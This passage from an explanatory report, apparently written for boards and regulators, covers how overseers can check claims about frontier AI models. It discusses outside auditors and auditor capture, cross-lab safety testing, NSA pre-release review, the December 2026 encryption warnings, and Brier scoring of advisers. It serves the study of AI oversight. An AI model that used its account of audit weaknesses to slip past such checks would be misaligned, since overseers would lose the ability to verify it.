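The most thorough option is to employ people who can run or check tests. Britain did this with AISI, which costs tens of millions of pounds a year. A bank may need only one person who can read a test log and isn't responsible for buying AI. In-house experts don't prevent careless retelling, though, as the ministers' letter about Mythos showed, so staff who ran a test should read the final wording of anything that cites it.

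An overseer can also pay an outside evaluator to answer a single question, which usually takes several weeks. The main danger is that the evaluator may want the developer's future business. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a random half of 473 plants in an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came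 from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

Talking to the testers takes an afternoon. Richard Feynman did this while investigating the Challenger disaster, as he describes in *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988). He asked three engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a shuttle flight short. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that he couldn't quantify it and, when Feynman pressed him, said 1 in 100,000. Because everyone wrote first, the engineers couldn't adjust their answers to match their manager's. Talking to the testers fails when a manager answers for them, or when an overseer mistakes one tester's opinion for the team's.

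Protected channels let dissenters reach the overseer without going through their managers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with directors at least quarterly. A channel like this costs little to set up, but someone has to investigate every report, including the mistaken ones. The Californian channel covers only catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act, so it wouldn't help an engineer who thinks a board paper exaggerates a test result. It is also hard to stay anonymous in a team of five.

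Finally, a second team can analyse the same raw results, which takes some skilled labour but no new access to the model. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football records and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and the estimates across all 29 ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to nearly three times the odds. Someone who saw only one team's analysis could not have told how much the answer depended on that team's choices.

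Some problems don't show up in the raw results, so a second team sometimes has to run its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 to find problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models. That finding is fairly credible because it favors a competitor. But the two companies chose to cooperate, and an overseer can't count on rivals doing so when the results might hurt them.

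### What American overseers can check in December 2026

The US government examines some models before release, but in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report of December 6, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's codebreaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He also wrote that no other federal agency has the skills and staff for this work.

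Private reviews may well keep dangerous models off the market. But they don't help a state regulator or a company board, who can't tell whether anyone reviewed a released model, what the standard was, or whether the model passed.

The public arrangement is a voluntary accord between the White House and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. By January 31, 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

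The companies will hire these auditors themselves, as the plants in Gujarat did. The audits could still be useful, since an auditor who approved a model that then caused a disaster would struggle to find more work. Directors on the board committee should ask who chose the auditor, who can dismiss the auditor, and whether directors will see the findings before management does.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4, compares three serious bills before Congress. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

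| Bill | Who would test the models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence before any release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

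The SAFE draft would shorten the reporting chain the most, because the government's own staff would run the tests. Its weakness is that evaluators who work inside a company may come to share the company's outlook, which is also a familiar worry about bank examiners. For the other two bills, a lot depends on who chooses and pays the verification organisations.

Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. If the doubling time stayed at AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can do would grow about 14-fold over those 18 months (2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14).

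### Encryption: a warning outsiders could not check

In early December 2026, boards and officials had to respond to an encryption warning based on secret evidence. Banks and websites mostly rely on two older families of public-key encryption, RSA and elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements.

AI findings about encryption can be easy to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone could test the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, and experts were needed to check it.

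The December findings came without code or a proof. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, described online rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described another rumour, that models were close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with big implications for encryption. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quoted a December 2 release in which the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. The NSA and two other federal offices issued a calmer joint statement the same day. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published their own statement.

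| Source | Wording | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours | Anthropic has broken RSA | Any evidence |
| NSA release, December 2 | With quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | Which systems the AI discoveries affect, and how badly |
| Joint government statement, December 2 | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Whether a slower or narrower threat exists |
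| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | "Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet"; no immediate threat to the public | The algorithms, the methods and the cost of an attack |
| VandeHei, December 6 | Labs have not cracked encryption but "plausibly COULD" with enough computing | How much computing, which encryption, how likely |

Apart from the rumours, these accounts are compatible. An attack that was slow, expensive and useful only against a few valuable targets would fit all of them. But the official statements omit VandeHei's condition, "enough" computing, and what "enough" means depends entirely on a number that nobody has published. Breaking a typical 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose an attacker can do a billion billion steps a second.

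| Steps the attack needs | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 14 days |

Cryptographers would call a drop from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹⁰⁰ steps a serious weakness, but bank accounts would still be safe. A drop to 2⁸⁰ would be an emergency. The phrase also has two possible meanings. The labs may have an attack that takes too much computing to run, or they may have no working attack yet but think that more computing would let their models discover one.

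The NSA's technical guidance didn't supply the missing information. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, none of which had been approved for national security systems anyway, without calling any of them broken. The NSA also suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if it thought all RSA was broken. The engineer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but this is only an informed guess.

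*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to the wrong discovery, theoretical attacks that Anthropic had published that week on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. The companies' statement later said that the warning and the attacks were unrelated and that the new weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards. A director who relied on Otto's account might have delayed moving to those standards, when the NSA wanted a faster move. Matishak and Martin, writing the same day as Otto, said the connection was unclear and pointed out that the NSA had mentioned "companies" in the plural.

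An overseer should record the pause in research separately, as reported and disputed. According to Faisal, The New York Times cited people familiar with the matter who said the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. VandeHei also reported a request, but wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two anonymous sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. These outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. The companies did not mention a pause in their statement, and Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the NSA was pushing back on the reports.

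An overseer could responsibly conclude that at least two AI companies have found real weaknesses in encryption that people use today. Both companies have said so in writing, and they are moving up their own switch to post-quantum encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to do that much work just for show. American officials probably started from the companies' disclosures, so their warning isn't fully independent, but the NSA is unusually well equipped to check the mathematics. The public evidence doesn't support claims that anyone can read a bank's traffic today, or provide a basis for predicting when someone could.

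A board can act without answering the remaining questions. Quantum computers were already a reason to replace old encryption, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Moving the most sensitive long-lived data to new encryption first is sensible under almost any reading of the December statements, but shutting down online banking would be justified only if the rumours were true.

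Governments could also get the claim checked without publishing the method. If a lab says it can break a cipher, an outside cryptographer can create a new key and ask the lab to recover it. If the lab says only that it could break the cipher with more computing power, it can break a smaller key while experts with security clearance check how the computing power needed grows with key size. The experts could then publish which algorithms are affected and roughly how much computing power an attack would take, if the government decided this was safe. An overseer should choose those experts, because a report from a panel picked by the labs or the NSA would be another one the overseer had to take on trust.

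### Scoring reports with the Brier score

An overseer who can't check a claim now can often check it later. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each claim, the overseer takes the probability the adviser gave it, subtracts 1 if it proved true or 0 if it proved false, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

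The outcomes in this table are real. The probabilities are invented, as if an adviser had given them before each result was known.

| Claim | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 30, 2026, AISI will report that a model has completed "Cooling Tower" | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| In the 2025 laboratory trial, a larger share of novices with AI than without it will complete all three tasks | 80% | False | 0.64 |
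| By September 30, 2026, a model will score at least 90% on FrontierMath | 40% | True | 0.36 |
| In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 will match the human-developed training method | 20% | False | 0.04 |
| By December 31, 2026, AISI will report that a model has solved "Zero Energy" | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.228** |

The adviser did only slightly better than someone who said 50% every time, and one confident mistake about the laboratory trial accounted for more than half of the error. Five claims are far too few to judge anyone by. If the trial had gone the other way, the same adviser would have scored 0.108.

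Scores are comparable only when advisers have judged the same claims, because an adviser who sticks to near-certainties will score better than one who takes on hard questions. Like any track record, the score is also nearly useless for judging claims about rare disasters.

### Calibration and telling true claims from false

A Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to claims that prove false. To separate the two, group the claims by the probability the adviser gave. For each group, let *p* be that probability and *s* the share that proved true, and let *b* be the share of all claims that proved true. Then

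Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + average of (*p* − *s*)² − average of (*s* − *b*)²

with each group counting in proportion to its size. The first term depends only on the claims. The second measures calibration error, and the third measures discrimination.

Suppose three advisers each judge the same 100 claims, of which 50 prove true. Ana gives every claim a 50% chance of being true. Ben and Cara each rate 50 claims as likely and 50 as unlikely.

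| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for "likely" claims, and share that proved true | 50%, 50% (all claims) | 70%, 90% | 90%, 60% |
| Probability for "unlikely" claims, and share that proved true | | 30%, 10% | 10%, 40% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the overseer. Ben is too cautious, but an overseer can correct for this by reading Ben's 70% as 90% and 30% as 10%, which would improve the score to 0.09. Correcting Cara's overconfidence would only bring the score to 0.24, because Cara can barely tell true claims from false ones. An overseer who has to choose should therefore prefer good discrimination to good calibration. The overseer needs a record of at least several dozen claims to make such corrections.

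In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian analysts' intelligence reports. Calibration and discrimination were both very good, much like Ben's. The forecasts accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes, calculated as the discrimination term divided by *b*(1 − *b*). Ben's figure would be 64%.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Even so, few of their forecasts were between 40% and 60%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and adjusting the stated probabilities after the fact removed much of the underconfidence.

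Unlike the Iraq case, these results show that an ordinary intelligence unit can produce reliable judgements for years. A minister who routinely discounted its warnings would have made them less accurate. But Barnes had managed the analysts, and some of the questions were easy. The record is also weak evidence about AI advisers, whose subject changes much faster and who, as a group, have mostly underestimated technical progress.

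### Writing claims that events can settle

Many capability claims never become clearly true or false. Some are too vague, some depend on a test that nobody runs, and some concern a model that the developer withdraws before anyone can check the claim. A good warning can prevent the event it predicted, as when a company fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it. Scoring the adviser as wrong in that case would penalize a useful warning.

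The remedy is to state an observable result, a deadline and who will decide whether the result occurred, as expert panels do. Claims about what a model can do are safer to score than claims about what criminals will do with it, because defenders may prevent the predicted crimes.

| As people usually say it | Why it won't resolve | A version that will |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could break encryption with enough computing" | No algorithm, cost or date | By December 31, 2027, NIST will withdraw approval for a 256-bit elliptic curve and cite an attack that needs no quantum computer |
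| "This model can't beat our security team" | Nobody has tried | In a test we will commission by March 31, 2027, the model will fail to take over our practice network in all ten attempts while our team responds |
| "AI helps novices make viruses" | No model, task or amount of help | In the next randomised laboratory trial with at least 300 novices, the group with AI will complete the core tasks at least 1.5 times as often |

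Each rewritten claim is narrower than the original. NIST might withdraw approval as a precaution, or a government might keep a successful attack secret, so scoring the first claim could give the wrong answer about the original. Two or three narrow claims about the same worry are better than one, provided the overseer remembers that they may all turn out true or false together.

The overseer should also decide beforehand how to treat a claim whose test never takes place. The simplest rule is to leave it out of the score. Someone who doesn't know the probability the adviser gave should judge the outcome, since people who know it may read an unclear result in the adviser's favour.

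Advisers may respond to scoring by choosing easy claims or refusing to give numbers. An overseer can limit this by setting some of the questions, giving every adviser the same ones, and using the scores to weigh future reports without punishing single mistakes. Publishing the number of void claims beside each score also helps, because an adviser who has a Brier score of 0.05 on six claims but 40 void ones has mostly avoided being checked.
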